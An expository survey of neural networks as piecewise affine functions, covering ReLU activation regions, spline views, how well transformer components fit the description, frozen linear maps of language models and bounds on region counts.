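# Neural networks as piecewise affine functions: approximation, generative models and the phases of training

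## What it means for a network to be piecewise affine

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Deep learning builds such functions from many simple steps and fits their parameters to examples. Some networks have many billions of parameters, and their engineers mostly treat them as black boxes, looking only at their inputs and outputs.

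Many neural networks can be described exactly using only matrices and inequalities. The space of possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A continuous function of this kind is called piecewise affine, though papers also call it an affine spline or a continuous piecewise linear function. Its graph is a chain of straight segments when the input is one number and a faceted surface when the input is two.

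Many networks are piecewise affine because practitioners returned to very simple functions for the nonlinear step inside a network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes this return, which made it possible to study networks using linear programming and the mathematics of polyhedra.

### Layers, neurons and training

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a scalar function σ, called the activation function, to every entry of the result, so its output is σ(Wz + b). Each neuron in the layer computes one entry of this output. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without an activation function, all the layers together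 would only multiply the input by one matrix and add one vector.

Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The average squared distance is a standard choice. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, each of which subtracts from every parameter a small multiple of the loss's derivative with respect to that parameter. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes this setup for mathematicians. The algebra that follows holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

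### From switches to a single matrix

An affine map has the form Ax + c, a linear transformation followed by a shift. Many papers write "linear" where they mean affine. A ReLU network is affine on pieces because each ReLU acts as a switch. If its input u is positive, the neuron is on and multiplies u by 1; otherwise it is off and multiplies u by 0. A layer of ReLUs therefore acts as a diagonal matrix D, with ones for the neurons that are on and zeros for the rest. For a layer with input z, weights W and biases b, the output is D(Wz + b).

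The matrix D depends on the input, which is where the nonlinearity hides. But take an input x, write down which neurons are on and which are off, and hold that record fixed. The record is the activation pattern of x. With the pattern fixed, every D is a constant matrix, and a two-layer network multiplies out to

D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) = D₂W₂D₁W₁x + D₂W₂D₁b₁ + D₂b₂.

This is Ax + c. With three layers the two parts are

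A = D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + D₃W₃D₂b₂ + D₃b₃,

and deeper networks continue in the same way. The matrix A, the slope matrix, is the product of all the weight matrices with the switch matrices between them. If the last layer has no ReLU, as is common, its D is the identity. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, give the formula for any number of layers and for other piecewise linear activation functions, where the diagonal entries are the slopes of the activation function in place of zeros and ones.

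A region is the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern. Whether a first-layer neuron is on depends on the sign of an affine function of x, so each neuron's state restricts x to one side of a flat boundary. Once the first layer's states are fixed, whether a second-layer neuron is on also depends on the sign of an affine function of x, which adds restrictions of the same kind. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. The regions fill the input space without overlapping and form the network's tessellation.

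We can find the affine map at a given input x without listing the regions. Inside a region, the slope matrix A equals the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, can compute this matrix directly. The shift is then c = f(x) − Ax.

### A network with three neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

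h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with biases −1 and 0. The second has the single row (1, 1), with bias −1.

At the input (2, 0.5), h₁ and h₂ are both 1.5, so both neurons are on. The output neuron receives 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, so it is on too, and every switch matrix is an identity matrix. The slope matrix is (1, 1) times W₁, which is the sum of W₁'s two rows, (2, 0). The shift is −2, with −1 from each layer's bias. In the region around this point, the network therefore computes 2x₁ − 2, which equals 2 at the point itself.

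At (2, 3), h₁ = 4, but x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₂ = 0. This removes the contribution of the second row of W₁, so the slope matrix becomes (1, 1) and the map is x₁ + x₂ − 2. Its value at (2, 3) is 3, which agrees with 4 + 0 − 1.

Three switches could take eight combinations, but only seven occur. The output neuron cannot be on when h₁ and h₂ are both zero, because it then receives −1.

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Where | Map |
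|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | x₁ > 1, x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ − 2 |
| on | off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| off | on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ > 1 | x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| on | on | off | x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 0 |
| on | off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂, 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 0 |
| off | on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, 0 < x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |
| off | off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

### Why deeper boundaries fold

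The first-layer neurons switch along two straight lines, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. The output neuron switches where h₁ + h₂ = 1, which is a different line in the plane depending on which first-layer neurons are on. The line is x₁ − x₂ = 1 where only h₂ is on, x₁ = 1 where both are on, and x₁ + x₂ = 2 where only h₁ is on.

The boundary is one line with two folds, each where it crosses a line from the first layer. From the lower left, it runs along x₁ − x₂ = 1 until it meets the first-layer line x₁ + x₂ = 1 at (1, 0). There h₁ turns on and the boundary bends to run straight up. At (1, 1) it meets the other first-layer line, h₂ turns off, and the boundary bends to the upper left along x₁ + x₂ = 2.

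The same is true in any number of dimensions, with hyperplanes (flat sets of one dimension fewer than the space) in place of lines. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, except for exceptional choices of weights, a neuron's boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region formed by the earlier layers, and bends only where it meets a boundary from an earlier layer. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) add in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* that, for almost all weights, these bent hyperplanes are exactly the walls of the tessellation. The regions then also meet face to face, so no corner of one region lies partway along the side of another.

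In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) compute the angle of a fold from the slope vectors of the neuron's input on either side: the cosine of the angle is the absolute value of their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. In the example, the slopes on the two sides of (1, 1) are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the cosine is 2/(2√2) and the boundary turns by 45 degrees. The slopes depend on the weights, so the biases affect where a fold falls but not how sharp it is.

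For a classifier that chooses between two classes, the boundary of the last neuron is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes. A complicated decision boundary is therefore a single hyperplane with many folds. The 2024 survey by Balestriero and colleagues shows the decision boundary of a five-layer network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies in photographs of 4,096 pixels. Even in a two-dimensional slice through three of the training images, the tessellation is very dense, and the decision boundary, folded by the earlier layers, zigzags through it.

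### Seven patterns, four formulas

The table above has seven rows but only four different maps. When the output neuron is off, y = 0 whatever the first layer's activation pattern, so four regions with different patterns merge into one affine piece. The number of activation patterns and the number of affine pieces are therefore different quantities, though papers have often used "linear region" for both.

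Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions. An activation region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, while the linear regions are the connected sets that remain after removing every point where the gradient is discontinuous. There are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions. For typical weights the two counts are close, because neighbouring activation regions usually have different gradients. The counts differ more in cases like the example, where every unit in a layer is inactive.

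Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use, along with several small errors in earlier papers that came from mixing them up. One of their examples is a six-neuron network on the plane that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), where x and y are now the two inputs. It has seven activation regions. Two of these have no area, since the first layer contains both ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), which are both zero only on the line y = 0. That leaves five regions with area. The function has only three formulas, 0, −x and −y, but the set on which it equals −y is a half-plane with an extra wedge attached. This set is not convex, so a definition that requires convex pieces splits it in two and gives a count of four. The three-neuron example gives only two different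 counts, seven under the two definitions based on activation patterns and four under the other four definitions.

A network's regions depend on its particular weights, whereas its affine pieces depend only on the function it computes. If a fourth neuron with an outgoing weight of zero is added to the example's first layer, the tessellation gains a new line but the function does not change. A claim about where a network's regions lie is therefore about how that network computes its function, and it may not hold for another network that computes the same function.

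### Networks as compositions of max-affine splines

Splines approximate complicated functions by joining simple pieces. It is hard to choose where one piece should end and the next begin. A free-knot spline fits these breakpoints to the target function along with the pieces. It is difficult to optimize even in one dimension, and there is no obvious way to extend it to two, let alone to the thousands of dimensions of an image.

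Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, the work from which the spline view of deep learning takes its present form, showed how networks get round this. (Others had already connected particular kinds of network to splines.) They start from the max-affine spline, which takes a set of affine functions and returns the largest:

s(x) = max over r of (αᵣ · x + βᵣ).

The r-th piece is the set of inputs where the r-th affine function is largest, so the formula doesn't need a separate list of pieces. The pieces adjust when a slope or an offset changes. Every continuous convex function with finitely many affine pieces can be written in this form.

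A ReLU neuron computes the maximum of two affine functions, 0 and w · x + b. A layer applies many neurons to the same input, and Balestriero and Baraniuk call such a layer a max-affine spline operator. A network is a composition of these operators. The composition is always piecewise affine, but in general it can't be written as a single maximum of affine functions, because such a maximum is convex and a negative weight in a later layer turns a convex function into a concave one.

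The three-neuron example has no negative weights after its first layer, and there the whole network does collapse to one maximum:

y = max(0, 2x₁ − 2, x₁ + x₂ − 2, x₁ − x₂ − 1).

At (2, 3) the four candidates are 0, 2, 3 and −2, and the output is 3. Changing the weight from h₂ to the output from 1 to −1 makes the map equal to 2x₂ − 2 where x₁ > x₂ > 1. The surface then has a ridge along x₁ = x₂ that no maximum of affine functions can reproduce.

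Balestriero and colleagues later also described the pieces of a layer as a power diagram. A Voronoi diagram assigns each point to its nearest centre; a power diagram does the same after subtracting a weight, which can differ between centres, from each squared distance. The centre for an input, also called the centroid, is the sum of the rows of the slope matrix at that input. In the example the slope matrix has only one row, so the centroids of the four pieces are (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A centroid can lie outside its own piece.

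The spline view also suggests a way to interpret a classifier's output. The score for class k is the inner product of x with the k-th row of A, plus the k-th entry of c. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the row a template. Engineers have long detected known signals in noise by taking the inner product of each known signal with the received one. On this interpretation, a network does the same, except that it selects its templates according to the input. At (2, 0.5) in the example, the template is (2, 0) and the inner product is 4, which the shift of −2 reduces to a score of 2. The templates are the same as saliency maps, the gradient images researchers use to show which pixels influence a score. For a piecewise affine network, such a map gives the exact slope of the score throughout the region.

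Balestriero and Baraniuk tested how much of the classification decision depends on the template, using CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network that they trained without biases reached 76.0% test accuracy from template matching alone. They then trained the same architecture with biases and batch normalization, a rescaling step that most practitioners used at the time. This network reached 80.6% with its full output but only 34.6% when they dropped the shift c. The template is an exact part of the computation in both networks, but in the second, more ordinary one, it predicts the class poorly by itself. Looking only at the slopes therefore misses much of what determines the class.

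### What the regions share

Because the network is continuous, the affine maps in neighbouring regions of the tessellation can't be chosen independently. Suppose two regions share a wall, with maps Ax + c on one side and A′x + c′ on the other. The maps must agree at every point of the wall, so A − A′ must send every direction along the wall to zero. It must therefore have the form u nᵀ, where n is the vector perpendicular to the wall. Once the map on one side and the position of the wall are fixed, only the vector u can be chosen freely on the other side.

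In the example, where the output is on, the slopes on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their difference, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the line and equals the weight row of h₂, the neuron that switches there. In general, u describes how the switching neuron's output feeds into the rest of the network.

Regions that do not touch are also linked, because they share weights. An independent map for each of the seven regions would take 21 numbers, but the network has only nine parameters. Changing the bias of h₁ from −1 to −2 changes two of the formulas, to 2x₁ − 3 and x₁ + x₂ − 3. The third nonzero formula stays the same but applies over a larger area. Balestriero and colleagues state that updating one neuron alters many regions, and that it is not possible in general to modify one region without changing others.

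Grigsby and Lindsey reprove a theorem that if no hidden layer of a network has more neurons than the input has coordinates, the set of inputs where the output exceeds a given threshold is either empty or unbounded. The example has two inputs and two hidden neurons, so no choice of its nine parameters can make y positive only inside a bounded region of the plane. Adding a third hidden neuron makes one such region possible but, except at degenerate thresholds, never more than one.

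These results are proved or calculated, but they don't show what the piecewise affine description is useful for. Mathematicians have known since the late 1980s that networks with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The harder question about expressive power is how many neurons a given accuracy requires, and whether folding by successive layers reduces that number.

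Other researchers have used this description to study trained networks. An image-generating network stretches or squeezes each region of its input space by an amount that depends on that region's slope matrix, which might explain why some outputs are common and others rare. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose looking for a network's features among the centroids of its regions, rather than among the neuron outputs that most current interpretability methods examine.

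During training, every gradient step moves the folds. Walker and colleagues cite experiments in which regions gathered along the decision boundary as networks came to generalize and to resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The algebra of regions cannot show whether that movement causes the improvement or only accompanies it.

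## Which networks fit the description exactly and which only approximately

The algebra of switches and slope matrices covers networks made of weight matrices, biases and ReLUs. Practical networks have other components too, and a single component that is not piecewise affine usually stops the whole network from being piecewise affine. Adding or composing piecewise affine functions gives another piecewise affine function, but multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input generally does not (x times x is x², which is curved everywhere), and neither does dividing by a quantity that depends on the input.

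### Components that fit exactly

| Component | Operation | Effect on the affine map |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | applies the same few weights to every patch of an image | a weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries |
| Average pooling | takes the mean of each patch | a fixed matrix |
| Max pooling | takes the largest entry of each patch | a switch matrix with a single 1 in each row |
| Skip connection | adds a layer's input to its output, z + g(z) | the slope A of g becomes I + A |
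| Leaky ReLU | returns au if u > 0 and bu otherwise | the diagonal of D holds a and b in place of 1 and 0 |
| Batch normalization with frozen statistics | computes p(u − m)/√v + q | a fixed rescaling and shift |

Max pooling adds boundaries between affine regions at inputs where two entries of a patch tie for the largest. Like the boundaries neurons create, these are flat within each region defined by the earlier layers. A skip connection changes the slopes of the affine pieces without adding boundaries.

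Batch normalization fits the description only after training, when practitioners fix m and v, which makes it an affine map. During training, m and v are the mean and variance of u over the batch of examples that the network processes together, so the output for one example depends on the others. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat batch normalization in its fixed form, and their program computes the exact regions of networks that combine it with convolution, pooling and skip connections.

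In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) restate an earlier theorem of theirs that covers most of the table. Any layer that applies a linear operation and then a convex piecewise affine one is a max-affine spline operator, with or without a skip connection. The theorem also covers the absolute value and maxout, which returns the largest of several affine functions.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The softmax is not piecewise affine, but it preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the decision boundary. The description applies to the scores before the softmax.

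### Components that break the formula

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. They alternate attention layers, which mix the vectors of different tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each vector separately. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) lists the activation functions of three model families from 2024 and 2025 with public weights: SwiGLU in Llama 3, an approximate GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. None of these functions is piecewise affine, and neither are the normalization layers and softmax attention that all three families also use.

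The simplest to check is SiLU, the standard form of Swish. It computes u·s(u), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is

s(u) + u·s(u)(1 − s(u)),

which is 0.93 at u = 1 and 1.09 at u = 2. No interval exists on which this slope stays constant, so there is no piece on which SiLU is affine. GELU has the same form, with the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution in place of s.

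SwiGLU is a gated unit that multiplies two functions of the same input, SiLU(Wx) and Zx, entry by entry. Both the smooth SiLU and the multiplication keep it from being piecewise affine. Even if a ReLU replaced the SiLU, each output entry would have the form (w · x)(z · x) wherever the ReLU is on, which is quadratic in x.

RMS normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector with two entries, the result is √2·x/‖x‖, which lies on a circle of radius √2. An affine map sends a straight segment to a straight segment or a single point, but RMS normalization bends any segment that does not point at the origin into an arc. Layer normalization first subtracts the mean of the entries, which is a linear step, and then divides in a similar way. In both cases the divisor depends on the current input even after training, whereas batch normalization can then use fixed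 statistics.

Attention computes a weighted average of token vectors after multiplying each of them by a matrix V. With two tokens, the output at the second position is

a·Vx₁ + (1 − a)·Vx₂, with a = s(r₁ − r₂) and rⱼ = (Qx₂) · (Kxⱼ)/√d,

where Q and K are weight matrices and d is the length of the vectors Qx₂ and Kxⱼ. If a were constant, this would be linear in the tokens. But a depends on the tokens through a product of two input-dependent vectors, inside an exponential.

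### Softening the switches

Balestriero and Baraniuk extend the spline view to smooth activation functions by making its switches probabilistic. A ReLU picks the larger of 0 and u, while their soft version averages the two, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its value. The weight of u is then eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1), which is the sigmoid s(u), so the average is u·s(u), the SiLU function. The same change turns max pooling into softmax pooling, an average in which larger entries count for more.

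The weights come from a Gaussian mixture model of the layer's input, which assumes that each input is the slope vector of one candidate piece plus random noise. The weight of a piece is the probability, given the input, that the input came from that piece. As the noise shrinks to zero, each probability goes to 0 or 1 and the activation becomes the ReLU again.

A parameter β controls how sharp the choice is. Balestriero and Baraniuk choose the weights that maximize β times the average value of the candidates plus (1 − β) times the entropy of the weights, which is highest when the weights are equal. For a ReLU, the solution is the general Swish function u·s(ηu), with η = β/(1 − β). Setting β to 0 gives the linear function u/2, setting it to ½ gives SiLU, and the function approaches ReLU as β approaches 1. Researchers originally found Swish by experiment, and this construction later provided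 a derivation. The construction does not produce GELU exactly, but Swish with η = 1.702 is a common approximation.

A soft network keeps the weights and biases of its hard counterpart. Each first-layer wall remains in place as the hyperplane where the two candidates have equal weight, and elsewhere their weights indicate how far an input is from the wall. The slope on either side is no longer constant. In deeper layers the walls also change shape. A neuron's input there is a smooth, curved function of x, so the set where it equals zero is generally a curved surface instead of a folded hyperplane.

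For a single neuron, the gap between SiLU and ReLU is largest near u = ±1.28, where it is about 0.28, and it falls to 0.03 at u = ±5. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights, so two networks can compute different functions even if the gap at each neuron is small. Balestriero and Baraniuk's experiments test another idea from the mixture model, that a network should do better when the weight vectors within a layer are orthogonal. Penalizing departures from orthogonality raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 80.3% to 84.0% at the highest of three learning rates. This is some evidence that the model is a useful source of designs, but the experiments don't measure how much the functions of smooth and ReLU networks differ, so they leave open how well the regions of a ReLU network describe a smooth one.

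The construction also does not cover gated units, normalization or attention. Even if attention copied Vxⱼ from only the highest-scoring token, the layer would not be a continuous piecewise affine function. Its output would be linear on each piece but would jump wherever two tokens tied for the highest score, and these ties would lie on curved surfaces because the scores are products.

### One block at a time

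A feed-forward block with ReLUs is a small piecewise affine network, regardless of the architecture around it. Its regions lie in its own input space, the space of token vectors at that depth, and every theorem about activation patterns and folded boundaries holds there. Balestriero and colleagues briefly note that transformers use the networks they study as building blocks, but say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers. If GELU replaces ReLU, the block has regions only in the softened sense. A SwiGLU block would be quadratic on each piece even if its gate were hard.

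A drawback of this approach is that its regions are sets of token vectors, not sets of prompts. To find the prompts whose token vectors land in a given region, we would have to trace the region's walls back through normalization and attention, which bend them. An RMS normalization just before the block, with its learned rescaling of each entry, also places essentially every vector on one ellipsoid. Regions that do not meet this ellipsoid do not affect the model's behaviour, but a count over the whole space would include them.

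### Freezing a language model at one input

Golden's method applies to the whole transformer, including its attention layers. Each component that is not piecewise affine has the form A(x)x, an input-dependent matrix times the input. For SiLU, A(x) is a diagonal matrix with entries s(u); for attention, it combines the mixing weights with V. Golden runs the model on one sequence, fixes every A at its value for that sequence, and computes the resulting linear map. For SwiGLU, he fixes SiLU(Wx) and lets Zx vary. The method requires layers without biases, and many open-weight models meet this requirement.

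The output, the vector from which the model predicts the next token, then becomes

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ,

with one matrix for each of the k input tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, because he obtains it by detaching the fixed factors from the software's gradient computation. The model's weights and predictions do not change.

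Golden first reported the method for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. In the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden used 64-bit arithmetic on models of up to 14 billion parameters and brought the error below 10⁻¹³. The error falls as the precision rises, as expected if rounding were its only source.

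Such accuracy does not make the frozen map equivalent to a region's affine map. By the product rule, a small change dx in the input changes A(x)x by

A(x)dx + (dA)x.

The frozen map contains only the first term. Inside a region of a ReLU network, the switches stay fixed, so dA is zero and the frozen map's matrix is the true Jacobian. In a transformer, dA is not zero. For SiLU at u = 2, the frozen slope is s(2) = 0.88, while the true slope is 1.09. The map frozen at u = 2 gives 0.88 at u = 1, where SiLU gives 0.73. The discrepancy is larger for RMS normalization, since doubling a vector leaves the normalized output unchanged but doubles the frozen map's output.

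Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input and found that the result was far from the model's output. This test omits an offset. The tangent map f(x*) + J(x − x*), where J is the ordinary Jacobian at the input x*, reproduces the output at x* by definition and is the best affine approximation near x*. In the SiLU example it gives 0.67 at u = 1, which is closer to the true value of 0.73 than the frozen map's result. The frozen map instead reconstructs the output without an offset, which assigns the whole output to the input tokens.

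The frozen map is also not unique. For one SwiGLU entry, SiLU(w · x)(z · x), Golden freezes SiLU(w · x), which gives a slope vector parallel to z. Freezing s(w · x)(z · x) instead, where s is the sigmoid, gives a slope vector parallel to w and exactly the same output. For any nonzero input x* and any output y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² maps x* to y*. Exact reconstruction at a single input therefore confirms the algebra and the code, but doesn't show that the chosen matrix is the right description of the computation.

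The same caution applies to the finding that the matrices have low rank. Golden measures their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so one direction dominates those matrices. Their exact rank can still be high. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 600 of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.06 and an exact rank of 601.

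The dominant directions relate to the text. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the singular vectors in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin" and to possible continuations such as "most". Golden also mixed a frozen map from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B while the model continued "Here is a painting of the", and the model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. The map evidently carries information about the phrase it came from, but this is a pilot result with a few examples. The method works because the map does not reproduce the normal output for the new phrase.

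Golden acknowledges that a frozen map fails a short distance from its input. He argues that this matters less for language models, because prompts contain only the vectors of actual tokens, not the points between them. That argument is reasonable for explaining a single prediction, but it doesn't help explain how a model treats similar prompts alike, since each sequence needs its own matrices. Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

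### What carries over to current language models

Very little of the region algebra holds as a theorem about a whole model with the components of Llama 3, Gemma 3 or Qwen 3. The frozen map provably reproduces the output at the input it was computed at, up to rounding. The Jacobian is also well defined at each input, so quantities computed from it, such as the factor by which a network stretches a small volume, are exact at that input. They are not constant over a surrounding region, which also affects the descriptors that researchers have computed on Stable Diffusion, an image generator with attention layers. The same limits apply to newer models that keep softmax attention, whatever their activation function.

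Counting boundaries near the data is an approximation. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, assume ReLUs in their theory but take measurements on transformers, including Pythia 160M, a small language model. They estimate local complexity by counting neurons whose input changes sign within a small neighbourhood of a data point. The count is well defined for any activation function, because the hyperplane w · z + b = 0 doesn't depend on that function, but a sign change means something different for a GELU than for a ReLU. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, whereas a GELU's slope is ½ at that point and changes gradually on both sides. In a GELU transformer, the count therefore only roughly indicates how much the feed-forward blocks bend the function near the data, and it doesn't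 directly include the bending that attention and normalization add.

Describing a language model as dividing the space of prompts into flat-sided regions, each with its own affine map, is only an analogy. Golden's revised version calls these models "pointwise" linear and states that they are not piecewise linear.

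## How many regions a network has and how their density is measured

A network with more regions can compute a more complicated function, so researchers have long used the number of regions to measure capacity. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of hidden neurons and the number of inputs almost completely determine how many regions it has.

### One layer

Each neuron in a single hidden layer switches along one hyperplane. Counting the regions therefore means counting the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space. Zaslavsky's theorem, a result from combinatorial geometry, gives the maximum as

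C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. Three lines in the plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, and twenty lines make at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211.

In the plane, we can derive the formula by adding the lines one at a time. The n-th line meets the earlier ones at no more than n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n segments. Each segment splits one existing piece of the plane in two, so the maximum number of pieces is 2 for one line, then 4, 7, 11 and so on. The same argument works in higher dimensions, where a new hyperplane adds as many pieces as the earlier hyperplanes cut it into.

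Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, explain that hyperplanes reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position. This means that any k of them, for k up to d, meet in a flat set of d − k dimensions, and no point lies on more than d of them. Hyperplanes chosen at random almost always satisfy this condition, so a one-layer network has the maximum number of regions for almost every choice of weights. Training can move the regions but, barring coincidences, cannot change their number.

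When n is no larger than d, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every activation pattern occurs somewhere. When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 conceivable activation patterns, but only 211 can occur on a plane.

### The largest count for a deep network

A neuron in a later layer can follow a different hyperplane in each region of the earlier layers, so the counts for successive layers can multiply. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, constructed networks that exploit this. Each layer folds its input space so that many separate cells land on top of one another, and every cut that the next layer makes there then appears in all of those cells. For d inputs and three hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and n₃, each at least d, the construction gives at least

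⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × ⌊n₂/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n₃, 0) + … + C(n₃, d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Every additional layer contributes another factor, so if the layers are at least 2d wide the maximum grows exponentially with depth.

An earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues has the same form without the powers of d (restated in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) later added 1 to each rounded quotient, under the stricter condition that every layer has at least 3d neurons.

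We can get an upper bound by applying Zaslavsky's formula inside every region at every layer and multiplying the results, but this bound is loose. For example, where only one neuron of a layer is on, the layer's output varies along a line, which 32 neurons in the next layer can cut into at most 33 pieces. Serra and colleagues proved a tighter upper bound.

The formulas give these values for 96 neurons and two inputs:

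| Arrangement | Quantity | Regions of the plane |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 96 | exact count for almost all weights | 4,657 |
| Three layers of 32 | maximum is at least (Pascanu and colleagues) | 135,424 |
| Three layers of 32 | maximum is at least (Montúfar and colleagues) | 34,668,544 |
| Three layers of 32 | maximum is at least (Serra and colleagues) | 44,182,609 |
| Three layers of 32 | maximum is at most (simple product) | 148,035,889 |

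Goujon and colleagues extended such bounds to every continuous piecewise linear activation function. The maximum number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with layer width and the number of pieces in the activation function. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2018) instead approaches such counts through tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition, so that a maximum of affine functions becomes a kind of polynomial.

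### The typical count

The constructions that reach these large numbers need carefully coordinated weights. One of them is a sawtooth function whose number of teeth doubles with every few extra neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of its pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, use this example to ask how many regions a network has when its weights aren't chosen to maximize the count. The smallest possible number is one, which occurs when all weights and biases are zero.

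Hanin and Rolnick first consider a straight line through the input space. A neuron creates a boundary at each point on the line where the weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold set by its bias. To create many boundaries, the sum would have to oscillate around that threshold. This rarely happens with random biases and moderate slopes, so each neuron adds only a few boundaries per unit of length, whatever its layer. They prove that, at random initialization, the expected number of regions along a segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons.

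In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to regions of full dimension. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, and for any cube above a certain size, the expected number of regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)ᵈ/d! if N ≥ d, and 2ᴺ otherwise.

The theorem covers feedforward ReLU networks with one output and no shared weights, which excludes convolutions. The weights must have a joint probability density, and so must any group of biases given all the other parameters. Two further conditions determine the constant T. First, there must be a constant G such that, for every neuron, every input and every m, the average m-th power of the length of the neuron's gradient is at most G^m. This limits how steeply a neuron's input can vary. Second, there must be a constant B such that the joint density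 of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most B^k. This limits how concentrated the biases can be around particular values.

Depth does not appear in the formula, but it can affect T. For the usual random initialization, Hanin and Rolnick's limit on G depends on the sum of 1/width over the layers. If all the layers have the same width, this sum is the depth divided by the width, and the limit from their first paper grows exponentially with that ratio. The bound is therefore independent of depth only for networks that are wide in proportion to their depth. A depth-independent bound might not hold for very deep, narrow networks, though Hanin and Rolnick point out that such networks are numerically unstable and hard to start training.

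The theorem limits the density of regions inside a cube. Hanin and Rolnick also argue, less formally, that the average number of regions over the whole space should be at most about Nᵈ/d!, which is roughly the number for a single layer of N neurons. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608. A single layer of 96 neurons has 4,657 regions, and the three-layer architecture can reach about 10,000 times the estimate.

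### What training does to the count

Gradient descent might find the rare weights that produce many regions. The theorem allows strongly correlated weights, so it can apply to trained networks, but nothing guarantees that G and B stay small during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore ran experiments to test whether training finds such weights.

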